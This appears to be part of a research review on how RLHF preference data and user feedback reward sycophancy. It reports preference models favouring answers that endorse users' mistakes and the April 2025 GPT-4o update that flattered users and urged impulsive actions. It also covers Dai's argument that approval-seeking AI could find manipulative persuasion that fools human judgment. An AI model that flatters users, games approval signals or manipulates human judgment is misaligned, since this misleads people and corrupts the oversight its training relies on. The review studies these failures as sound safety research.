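In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with users is often appropriate, because users are often right. They used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user, and to judge whether the user's claims were valid. In a check of 299 examples, the grader's judgement matched the human majority on 92%. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

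| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters are right to prefer answers that agree with valid claims. A preference model trained on their choices might still learn that agreement is good in general and overrate answers that endorse mistakes. Raters could recognise these exploits by reading the answers, so new comparisons could correct them. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying because the raters themselves preferred the answers that validated the claims.

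Chatbot Arena voters compare answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write the prompt are worse judges of sycophancy, because they may believe a mistake it contains. The table is consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in many other ways, and the conjecture remains untested.

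Shapira and colleagues measured how preference models treat mistakes in prompts. For each prompt that contained a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Open preference models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on the prompts where it scored higher and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment involved no human raters, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from people.

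### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when users' approval is used directly in training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

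The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before launch, but none of the tests used to decide launches measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early test phase for some releases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and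 says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

In this case, user feedback was probably part of the problem. More thumbs-up data, even if recent, would have strengthened the signal that favoured agreement. The user trial was also a poor check on training because it measured much the same kind of approval that training had rewarded.

This evidence has limits. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and publishes no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Chandna and colleagues also stress that user feedback differs from the hired annotators' judgments that standard RLHF relies on. People did recognise the problem within days, once they had seen how the model behaved over many conversations.

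### Quick and considered judgments

A person who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may regret it after following the advice. For most tasks, the intended goal is defined by the rater's considered judgment, meaning what they would conclude with enough time, the relevant facts and any help needed to understand them. Wen and colleagues make the same choice when they say that untimed experts typically establish $R^*$. A quick verdict is often good evidence of the considered one, but the preference model learns the quick verdict, including its mistakes.

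A quick reaction can also be what matters, as with a joke, and people may still like a trait after reflection. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into facets and links excitement, but not obsequiousness, to positive perceptions. An enthusiastic tone is not an exploit if users still want it after thinking about it.

Users may find it hard to notice when a model's agreeable manner has affected their judgment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Asking people whether an answer is biased may therefore fail to reveal sycophancy.

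### Whether considered judgment can be fooled too

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has suggested that human values may have adversarial inputs too. He argues that people, like trained networks, may judge sensibly only in a small range of familiar situations and almost at random outside it. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want could then end up searching for inputs that fool them, such as entertainment more addictive than any current game or moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

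Dai also thinks attack is easier than defence. An AI can easily check whether a person has accepted a view, so it can learn to persuade by trial and error. Defining a score that separates manipulation from useful information is much harder.

One researcher thought the analogy between people and neural networks was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly, so they should be able to notice when something is fooling their intuition. Dai answered that reasoning and intuition can go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories already exploit such weaknesses, and that stronger optimisation would find more of them. Another researcher agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, but said the remedies would have little in common with those for neural networks.

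A different objection is that a person's values can't be wrong by their own standard. The objector expected to be indifferent between two wholly alien situations, rather than rank them at random. Dai replied that some values, such as those with a deep philosophical justification, are better grounded than others, and that people can use philosophical reasoning to decide how to extend their values to new cases.

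People recognise some inputs that fool the preference model only later or with help. A rater who accepts a false proof today and finds the error tomorrow has sound standards, but today's label still trains the preference model. One reader posed a dilemma that leaves out such cases: if people can never identify these inputs, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, their full values are not really vulnerable.

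The experiments with raters do not settle whether Dai is right. They used questions with known answers, so they tested judgments of fact, while his strongest claim is about values. Ordinary RLHF also searches for weaknesses in human judgment only indirectly, since people judge thousands of answers rather than millions. But the preference model scores all of them, and an answer that exploits a weakness it learned from people may also fool people.

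### Aids for raters

More time should help when raters have something to check. In the passages task, the correct answers come from three to five people who worked without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently answer such questions. But Wen and colleagues did not test how well people judge the trained policies' arguments without a time limit, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Giving raters more time may not help much on its own. The specialised preference model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit but could not read the whole passage, and training a policy against that model raised the raters' error rate the most. This may be partly because the preference model did not have the passage either. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that evaluators often skimmed or matched keywords, and that fluent writing swayed them more than factual accuracy.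 Such raters would need a reason to check the facts as well as more time.

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes and are right more often than not. If each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of judging a pair correctly, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a misleading answer lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who share working conditions may share the resulting biases. Discarding labels on which raters disagree would then miss the mistakes they share.

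There is little evidence on expert raters. Wen and colleagues did not compare people of different skill. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that did not show up in its user trial, but they were not rating answers for training, and their doubts were vague. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts did a related task, checking an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. After seeing the AI's ratings, they revised only 21% of their own where the AI's assessment contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

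A language model could instead write critiques that point out errors for raters to verify. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such help, including debates between models and automatic test cases, had not measured whether it works on subtle, misleading errors. The one exception they named was Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques. Tests are a promising way to help raters check programs, since many of the wrong programs that the raters accepted failed the benchmark's larger set of tests.

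A critic that resembles the policy may miss the policy's errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate as a judge on questions where it had needed a user's feedback to repair a flawed answer than on questions where it could make the repair alone. Such a critic would help raters least on the answers where they most need help, unless it has information or skills that the policy lacks.
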